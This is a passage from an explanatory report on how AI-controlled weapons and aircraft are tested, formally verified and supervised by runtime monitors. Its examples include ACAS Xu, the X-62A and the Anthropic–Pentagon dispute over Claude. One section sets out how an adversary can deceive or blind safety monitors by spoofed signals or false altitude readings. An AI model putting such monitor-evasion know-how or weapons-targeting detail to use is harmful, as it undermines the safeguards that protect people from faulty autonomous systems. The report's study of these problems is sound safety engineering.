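In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, quarrelled publicly over how much testing is enough. Anthropic's contract let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

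Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. On weapons, he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, that they can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might one day be vital to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

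The Pentagon's reply barely addressed reliability. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused to give way, Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

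Amodei and Parnell were largely answering different questions. Amodei's claim is technical, and people with no stake in the contract support it. Cummings calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because its output varies in uncontrolled ways and it can't reliably reason, judge spatial relationships or check its own work. But she prefers strict testing to outright bans, and her argument doesn't imply that a supplier should have the last word. Parnell's claim is about who decides how the armed forces fight, and a government has a fair case that this should be elected officials and their appointees, not a company. That case would be stronger if the Pentagon could point to a test showing when a model is ready, but its own directive gives only "sufficient confidence" as the standard.

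Such a test would be hard to design for a general-purpose language model. Engineers can at least list the conditions in which a tank detector has to work, but a language model accepts almost any input, so nobody can say what 3,000 representative trials would look like. Most of its missions could take place in conditions that were never tested. Neither Amodei's statement nor Parnell's included a failure rate.

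NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Small Wars Journal adds that contracts must bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The military has good reason to want that rule, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But a supplier may also be the first to learn of a fault, from its own tests or from other customers, and it may now have to persuade the government before it can withdraw a faulty model that the military is already using.

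## Proving limits on behaviour before use

Even 3,000 successful firings leave countless inputs that nobody has tried. For some networks, engineers can cover a whole range of inputs at once with a mathematical proof, because a frozen network is a fixed function built from simple arithmetic. *Formal verification* of a network *f* proves a statement of this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y

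The engineer chooses both sets. For steering formula B, which matched the pilot's four recordings, the statement is true if X is every distance from 0 to 3 metres and Y is every turn that doesn't point away from the path. If X extends to 6 metres, the statement is false, and a verification program should find a *counterexample*, such as the distance of 6 metres, where the formula turns 6 degrees away from the path.

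### Computing bounds by hand

Suppose a small network steers a drone that is *d* metres to the right of its path. It has two hidden neurons, both ReLUs:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, d)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, d − 2)

turn = 5h<sub>1</sub> − 5h<sub>2</sub>

The output is how far the drone turns left, in degrees. It grows by 5 degrees per metre until it reaches 10 degrees, then stays there. The engineers want to prove that, at any distance from 0 to 4 metres, the drone never turns away from the path and never turns by more than 15 degrees.

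The simplest method calculates the range of each value in the network from the range of the input. If *d* is between 0 and 4, then h<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 4 and h<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 2. The smallest possible turn combines the smallest h<sub>1</sub> with the largest h<sub>2</sub>, which gives −10 degrees. The largest combines h<sub>1</sub> = 4 with h<sub>2</sub> = 0, which gives 20. The computed range, −10 to 20, contains every turn the network can produce, but it is wider than the true range of 0 to 10 and too wide to prove either claim.

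The bounds are loose because the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same *d*. A 20-degree turn would require the drone to be 4 metres from the path for one neuron and at most 2 metres for the other. In a deep network the bounds usually loosen further with every layer, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

Splitting the input range tightens them:

| Distance (m) | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Computed turn (degrees) |
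|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 5 to 15 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 15 |

Together the three rows prove both claims. Better tools also carry formulas through the network instead of just numbers. For example, beyond 2 metres both neurons are active, so the turn is 5d − 5(d − 2), which is exactly 10.

When a neuron may be either active or inactive, a tool can examine the two cases separately, but *n* such neurons can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

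### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

Katz's team tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scored five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

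The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and that another network always outputs "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. After an 11-hour search, they found that one property did not hold. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network could output something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A check on strong turns ran out of time.

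The most instructive failure involved a property that seemed obviously desirable. It required that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. The fault lay in the engineers' specification. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice.

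In 2017, proving one property took an average of 2.7 hours per network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in under five seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. At this speed, engineers can rerun a similar set of proofs in an afternoon each time they retrain a network.

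The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it solved only 38 of 60 problems about networks known to be hard to verify.

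Verification tools can have bugs too. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a drone's processor rounds numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on the hardware. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### From one decision to a whole flight

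The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice and do not establish that the two aircraft will miss each other, which requires a proof about the closed loop of network and vehicle. Engineers start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the network could give, and use a model of the vehicle to bound the states that could follow. Repeating this gives the *reachable set* at each moment. If the reachable set never touches a forbidden region, and the model is right, no flight from the starting set can enter that region during the period covered.

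Loose bounds do more damage in a control loop because each step starts from the bounds calculated in the previous one. Suppose a drone is within 10 metres either side of its path and corrects by half the error. After one correction it is within 5 metres. Plain interval arithmetic ignores the link between position and correction, so it subtracts a correction between −5 and 5 from a position between −10 and 10 and gets a range of −15 to 15. The next step gives −22.5 to 22.5. The computed range grows without limit while the real drone settles onto its path. Modern tools avoid much of this growth by recording how the correction depends on the position, but they don't always succeed. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft-docking problem in which simulated flights looked stable but one tool's reachable set "explodes".

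The same competition produced a proof for a learned quadcopter controller with 12 state variables: position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, each in three dimensions. The controller has three layers of 64 neurons and updates its commands ten times a second. The proof covers every starting position within 0.4 metres of the origin in each direction, with each component of velocity up to 0.4 metres per second. From any of these starts, the drone reaches an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each of the six varying dimensions.

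This proof covers a realistic number of variables, but it assumes that the drone starts exactly level and without any rotation, and its model contains no wind. If a gust tilts the drone by one degree before the start, the proof no longer applies.

In another problem from the competition, the result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond to advice. A collision-avoidance system gives climb and descent advice to a pilot descending towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically over ten seconds when the initial descent rate is 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, the same networks fail at that rate, and the proof holds only at 19.5 feet per second. Results can also depend on assumptions about timing.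 For a learned controller balancing a pendulum, three tools proved the required behaviour with commands updated every 0.05 seconds, while a tool that assumed continuous updates found a violation.

### Certifying a return to safety

A reachable set usually covers a few seconds or minutes. A *Lyapunov function* can cover all later time. It shares little more than a name with the Lyapunov exponent. The function, *V*, gives every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. Engineers then look for a limit *c* such that

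V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state with V ≤ *c*, apart from the goal itself. A vehicle that starts in this region can never leave it, because *V* would have to rise, and under mild conditions it ends up at the goal.

For the drone that corrects by half its error *e*, V = e² works, since each correction divides *V* by four. If the camera can see the path only from within 20 metres, the certified region is V ≤ 400, with no guarantee beyond it. Most real vehicles have a similar limit. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) studies a two-wheeled balancing robot whose motors are too weak for any controller to recover from every state. The certified region can also be smaller than the region from which the vehicle would recover, as *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) points out, because it depends on which *V* the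 engineers found.

For complicated vehicles, developers train a second network to serve as *V*. A verifier searches for a state where *V* fails to fall, the developers add that state to the training data, and they repeat until the verifier finds none. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), such methods scale to systems with six to twelve state variables. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates and a solver or the proof checker Lean to check them. A bad guess only wastes time, because the checker rejects it.

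Certificates for aircraft still tend to cover small regions and gentle conditions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers a quadcopter that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The state space extends 0.4 metres to either side of the target and allows about 17 degrees of tilt. The modelled wind accelerates the drone by only 0.003 metres per second squared, which would move it about 15 centimetres in ten seconds if nothing corrected it.

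*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves a related property, contraction, for a quadcopter with ten state variables. Contraction here means that nearby paths move closer together throughout a stated region. In simulation, some flights left the region and came back, but the guarantee doesn't cover their behaviour outside it.

For larger problems, some researchers use sampling instead of proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses a million random states to support its safe region for a quadcopter in varying disturbances. If none of them failed, the rule of three would put the failing share below about 3 in a million. That would be strong evidence that failure by chance is unlikely, but an enemy could still search for any states that fail.

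### What nobody can write down

The controllers above receive a few measured quantities, such as height and speed, but a strike drone's detector receives an image, and nobody can write down the set of all images that show a tank.

Researchers therefore prove how a network behaves on particular photographs and slightly altered versions of them. The 2026 competition included a smaller relative of the YOLO detectors that many Ukrainian drones use, with images only 52 pixels wide. In 66 of 72 cases, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still detect the object in a given image after any change to the pixels within a small limit. For networks that read road signs, it found a change that made the network misread the sign in 36 of 45 cases and proved none safe. Another set of problems involves moving the camera instead of altering pixels arbitrarily, but only by distances such as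 a hundredth of a millimetre. Snow, smoke or a new viewing angle changes an image far more than these tests do.

Putting a generative network in front of the detector partly solves this problem. The input is then a handful of numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle and a few settings for the surroundings, and a verifier can check their whole range. Ladner and colleagues include several problems of this kind. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover snow if the generator was trained only on summer photographs.

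The correct output is just as hard to specify. A proof that a detector gives the same label to a photograph and to every version of it altered within a set limit doesn't show that the label is right. If the label is wrong, the detector is provably wrong on all of those images. No formula defines "hostile vehicle" in terms of pixels. A pickup truck can look the same whether it carries soldiers or refugees, so a specification based only on images can't separate the lawful target from the unlawful one, however much computing power the verifier has.

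Proofs about flight avoid that difficulty but depend on a model of the vehicle. Suppose the drone that corrects by half its error moves *k* times as far as commanded. Its error is then multiplied by 1 − 0.5*k* in each cycle. The proof assumed *k* = 1, which halves the error. With *k* = 5, the error is multiplied by −1.5, so the drone swings further out each cycle even though the proof contains no mistake. The model may itself be learned. A Lyapunov problem in the 2026 competition replaces a quadcopter's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. Two tools answered all 80 questions in that set, but their answers are about the approximation rather than the original equations.

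Engineers can account for some distribution shift by requiring the proof to hold for every *k* in a range, such as 0.5 to 1.5. This is easy for the simple drone because its error shrinks for any *k* above 0 and below 4. A wider range generally makes a proof harder to find and may shrink the certified region. As with domain randomisation, the real drone can also fall outside the range the developers chose.

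### Proving the small parts

Advocates of verification can accept all this and reply that not every part of a weapon needs a proof. Engineers can assume the detector might output anything and prove that the rest of the system keeps the consequences within limits.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a marked area. It flies at up to 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react. It travels up to 10 metres before it starts braking and another 40 while braking (20²/(2 × 5)). A handwritten rule that overrides the steering 50 metres before the boundary therefore keeps the drone inside, regardless of the camera's input. The override could also hand control to a separate controller with its own proof.

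The reply is a good one, and ACAS Xu supports it, since current tools can readily verify a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Its weak point is that the fence depends on an accurate position. Under jamming, that position may come from a learned terrain-matching network, and the proof would then have to cover camera images again. A time limit needs only a working clock. A drone that must shut down after 60 seconds can travel at most 1.2 kilometres at 20 metres per second, or 1.8 kilometres with a tailwind of 10. Such limits are crude and do not stop the drone from attacking an ambulance inside the area, so someone still has to find out before launch what else is there.

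## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

A rule that overrides a drone's steering 50 metres before a boundary is a simple form of *runtime assurance*. In this design, a monitor checks a complex controller and switches control to a simpler, trusted one before the vehicle breaks a limit. Engineers can then fly a learned policy without proving it safe, because they need a formal proof only for the monitor and the backup.

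### Policy, monitor, switch and backup

Engineers call the standard version Simplex. The learned policy proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach by obeying it. A switching rule decides whether that state is safe. If it isn't, the backup controller's command goes to the motors instead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

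command = u<sub>policy</sub> if the predicted next state is in S, otherwise u<sub>backup</sub>

S is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. A vehicle can be outside S before it has broken any limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

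*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the vehicle safe or make it safe again, so it can be simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof doesn't depend on what the main controller is, so engineers needn't repeat it when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for learned software. Retraining a detector every month resets its count of clean firings to zero each time, but a proof that the vehicle will stay above a minimum altitude still holds. The same paper warns that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

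### An altitude floor

Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground, and its backup controller levels the drone and climbs. The drone is descending at *v* = 10 metres per second. The monitor and motors take τ = 0.5 seconds to react, after which the backup can accelerate the drone upwards at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. The policy is still in control during the delay. Since nobody has proved anything about it, the engineers assume that it dives as hard as it can, at *d* = 4 metres per second squared. Before the drone stops descending, it loses

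vτ + dτ²/2 + (v + dτ)²/(2a) = 5 + 0.5 + 14.4 = 19.9 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch at about 50 metres. The margin changes a good deal with the drone's speed, delay and climbing ability:

| Descent (m/s) | Delay (s) | Upward acceleration (m/s²) | Height lost (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 34.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 58.9 |

If a heavier payload halves the drone's upward acceleration and nobody updates the monitor, a drone that switches to the backup controller at 50 metres sinks to about 16 metres, which may be below the treetops. An altimeter that reads 10 metres too high would use up half of the original margin.

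Engineers can calculate and store the safe states before the flight, or they can have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second and switch to it when the simulated drone comes close to the floor. According to Hobbs and colleagues, storing the states requires less computing in flight but is often over-cautious for complicated vehicles. Simulation adapts more easily to changes, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

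The switching rule must also specify when the policy regains control. If the policy regains it as soon as the drone is safe, it may immediately dive again, and control will switch back and forth between the policy and the backup. A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as level flight at 70 metres.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes gradually instead of switching. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Height above the floor is a simple example. The filter permits only commands *u* that satisfy

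ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink each second by no more than a fixed proportion of what is left. At the edge nothing is left, so the margin may not shrink at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's, which means minimising ‖u − u<sub>policy</sub>‖².

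Suppose the command is a vertical speed and α is 0.5 per second. The drone may then descend at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres above the floor, and at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres above. If the policy outputs a descent speed of 6 metres per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at 20 metres and reduces it to 2 metres per second at 4 metres.

This simple filter assumes that the drone can change speed as fast as the rule requires. At 20 metres above the floor, a drone following the limit exactly must brake at 5 metres per second squared, the most the example drone can manage. At 40 metres, the rule would allow the drone to descend at 20 metres per second but then require it to brake twice as hard as it can. The function *h* must therefore account for what the vehicle can do, and finding such a function for a real aircraft is difficult.

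Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid writing that function down. Their system computes the margin in flight by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · u<sub>pilot</sub> + λ · u<sub>backup</sub>

The weight λ is close to 0 deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The resulting command takes much less computing, but it is not the closest permitted one.

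Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team tested the system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, at 14 test points over five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the system began to intervene further from the floor than it needed to.

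In all 14 tests, the system supervised a human rather than a learned policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier-function filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. For small processors, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex switching, partly because blended controllers are hard to certify formally.

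### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An altitude monitor compares a measured number with a limit, but no instrument measures whether a camera image resembles the training data. Developers therefore train or build a detector of *out-of-distribution inputs* to estimate this. The detector takes the image, or the recognition network's internal numbers for it, and returns a score for how unusual the input is. One design uses a second network, trained only on familiar scenes, to compress and rebuild the image. A large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar scene. Another design measures how far the recognition network's internal numbers lie from those for the training images. A third runs several separately trained networks and measures how much they disagree.

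Developers set the alarm threshold using familiar images that were not used in training. They choose a score that only a small share of these images exceed, and that share is the false-alarm rate. The rate of missed alarms depends on how unfamiliar images score, which developers can measure only for conditions they have thought of.

Lowering one rate raises the other. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in familiar conditions, and an identical curve two standard deviations higher in snow:

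| Familiar images that raise a false alarm | Snowy images that raise no alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 86% |

At 20 images a second, even a 1 per cent false alarm rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average. The monitor could wait until most of the last ten images have raised an alarm, but that takes up to half a second. In the altitude example, half a second of extra delay raised the switching height by about 12 metres.

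In the model-car experiment by Mao and colleagues, a separate detector was a much better indicator of changed conditions than the network's confidence. But a detector of unusual images can't detect a change in the correct label if the image stays the same, as with the pickup trucks that carry refugees. It may also raise an alarm at an odd cloud that doesn't affect the target's label.

### Thresholds with a stated error rate

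*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model predicts the lowest height a drone will reach during a manoeuvre. Developers fly the manoeuvre 99 times, record how far the drone sank below each prediction, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 4 metres, the monitor subtracts 4 metres from each new prediction and hands control to the backup if the result is below the floor.

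If the next flight is a random draw from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th of the original errors is therefore at least 90 per cent. In general, with *n* calibration flights and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

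Developers need at least 999 calibration flights for a guarantee of 99.9 per cent. As with the rule of three, a stronger guarantee requires more flights.

The ranking argument fails under distribution shift, because a flight in snow is not a random draw from flights in clear weather. If 5 per cent of missions are flown in snow and every prediction there is badly wrong, the guarantee falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent overall and to zero in snow. Developers can give more weight to the calibration flights that resemble the new conditions, but they have to know how common each condition has become. They can also adjust the threshold after each error, but they seldom receive error data from a strike drone that destroys itself.

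*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the method to alerts for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. It calibrates the alerts on simulated flights, so its guarantee holds for real flights only to the extent that the simulator matches the aircraft.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter jets provide the best flight evidence for runtime assurance, although the supervised controller is usually a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

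Air Combat Command's requirements for Auto GCAS address both missed and false alarms. The system must prevent collisions with the ground and activate only when necessary. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor was shouting "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

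The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, Tal Galaor, credits the ground-collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is buying it for its F-16s, and the US Navy is about to install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week. Counts of saves differ between organisations. The Air Force Safety Center classes three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the software, is sure of only one of them, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

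Still, this is strong evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from a controller that has stopped working properly. The backup's task is easier because the ground doesn't move, maps show where it is, and pulling up is nearly always right. A backup for target selection would be harder to build because no such map shows which vehicles are lawful targets.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

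Learned agents have also flown a full-size fighter inside such limits. The X-62A is a two-seat aircraft that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and their core has not changed since engineers proved it in the late 1990s, according to The Air Current. The aircraft can disengage the test software when it detects an unsafe command, and a safety pilot can also disengage it, according to the contractor Calspan.

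Learned agents piloted the X-62A on 12 test flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, against simulated opponents. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours. The programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. In dogfights, the X-62A and crewed F-16s came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never used their switch.

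This is an achievement, but the sample is small. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The engineers also kept changing the software, so the flights didn't test a single fixed policy. Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic trips cut in, so it is unclear how much the agents depended on them. Officials declined to tell reporters how often the agents won, according to Defense News (2024).

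Some of the safety came from changes engineers made on the ground. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers added one before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Pilots then noticed that an agent approached the other aircraft too fast when lining up a gunshot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training, as Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes.

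The agents also had an easier task than a weapon would. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the follow-up programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Aerospace America that they had worked with "perfect" information instead of data from live sensors. That has begun to change. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 intercepts over eight X-62A flights in which an agent relied on an operational sensor.

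In 2024 Valpiani said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term route to certification, because officials could certify the monitor and backup by familiar standards. But the X-62A also had a pilot on board as a second backup, which a strike drone lacks.

### When there is nowhere safe to go

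Most monitors protect the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on driving concentrates on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. For a strike drone this protection ends too early, because the drone attacks by colliding with its target. A monitor that enforces a minimum altitude has to lift that limit when the attack begins, and the trigger may be a learned model's score for "tank". If the model has mistaken an ambulance for a tank, the limit can no longer prevent the drone from diving on it.

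A backup also needs a *safe state* to put the system in, a condition in which the system does no harm. In the examples Hobbs and colleagues list, a car or a hovering aircraft can come to rest, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Even stopping can do harm, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A loitering munition can circle only until its fuel or battery runs out, and then it comes down with its warhead. A missile whose motor has burned out can neither stop nor circle.

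Fewer options remain as the weapon approaches its target. Suppose a drone dives at 40 metres per second, takes half a second to react to an abort order and can then accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared. To shift its point of impact by 20 metres, it needs about 1.9 seconds, in which it covers about 77 metres. An abort ordered closer to the target than that can't shift the impact by the full 20 metres. Yet the detector is most likely to detect a mistake at close range, where the target fills the most pixels.

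If the weapon can't fly away, designers have three main ways to make it less harmful:

- It can steer for open ground, provided that it knows where open ground is.
- It can disarm its fuze, but several kilograms of drone still hit something at speed, and an unexploded warhead may lie there for years.
- It can destroy itself in the air, which scatters fragments over whoever is below.

Self-destruction also needs another way to set off the warhead, and in the fuze example an extra switch raised the risk of a premature explosion by half. The best fallback depends on what is below the weapon, so no single one suits a whole flight.

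Armed forces have long dealt with a simpler form of this problem. A Hague Convention of 1907 bans torpedoes that do not become harmless after they miss. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to break off an attack or get further input from an operator if they can't complete it within a set time and area. These limits reduce the number of people a faulty weapon can reach, but designers still have to decide where it comes down when the time is up.

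### Supervision over a jammed link

A human supervisor can be another backup. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which proposed limits on autonomous systems in 2019, says the supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working link or physical control. It reported that year that operators supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time. Most of those weapons defended ships or bases against incoming projectiles, and the vast majority did not move around. The ICRC considers supervision an absolute minimum, but warns that people trust machines too readily and lose track of what is happening.

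Supervision also takes attention. If one operator watches ten drones, each drone raises one alarm a minute, and each alarm takes ten seconds to check, then every minute brings 100 seconds of checking. The operator has to skip some alarms or approve them without looking properly.

Jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone, and often the video that is the operator's only way to follow the attack. Designers have to choose what the drone does when the link is lost. If it aborts unless it receives a "continue" signal, say every two seconds, supervision is a real safeguard, but any enemy with a jammer could stop every attack. If it carries on, the human safeguard disappears wherever there is jamming, and jamming is the main reason for putting guidance software on the drone.

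A compromise is to let a drone without a link finish an attack on the object its operator chose, but not look for a new one. Last-mile targeting roughly follows this rule. A human still chooses the target of each attack, but the rule doesn't help if the tracker slips from the chosen tank to a nearby tractor. Nobody can intervene when a drone searches for its own targets out of contact, so any protection has to come from the limits its crew set before launch and from its own monitors.

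### An enemy who triggers the fallback

The enemy can exploit the monitor by deceiving it. If unfamiliar images make a drone abort, enemy soldiers can paint odd patterns on their vehicles. If leaving an area makes it abort, they can broadcast false satellite signals that make the drone appear to be outside the boundary. They can also hide a danger from the monitor. In the floor example, a false altitude reading 30 metres too high would keep the monitor from switching until the drone was 20 metres above the ground.

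Error rates from tests don't cover attacks on a monitor's measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control in radio networks, found that the earlier guarantees it surveyed assume the monitor's errors are zero or random. The errors an attacker causes are neither. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test of a neural controller, doesn't cover such attacks either, because it explicitly assumed there would be no adversaries.

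The objection is more serious for some fallbacks than for others. If the drone climbs away and lands in an empty field, the enemy has an easy defence, but nobody nearby is worse off. An enemy who can make the image unfamiliar might otherwise have fooled the detector into a wrong strike, which does more harm than an abort. If the drone destroys itself, the enemy can choose the moment, perhaps when it is over a town or the troops who launched it. A fallback should therefore be acceptable even if the enemy triggers it at the worst time. Engineers can make it harder to trigger by having the monitor compare instruments that fail in different ways, such as a barometer, a satellite receiver and a motion sensor.

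An enemy who causes needless aborts can also weaken the monitor indirectly, because a commander who keeps losing drones this way has good reason to raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off. In the snow example, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent also raises the share of snowy images that pass without an alarm from 24 to 63 per cent.

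## How a failure would be investigated

If a commander has raised a drone's alarm threshold, the drone may fly on through snow without a warning and hit the wrong vehicle. Investigators may find no failed part in the wreckage, so they depend on records of what the sensors received, how the software processed it and what data the developers used for training.

### Evidence, and what a strike destroys

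| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What is left after the drone explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor readings | What the software had to work with | Whatever the drone transmitted before it lost its link |
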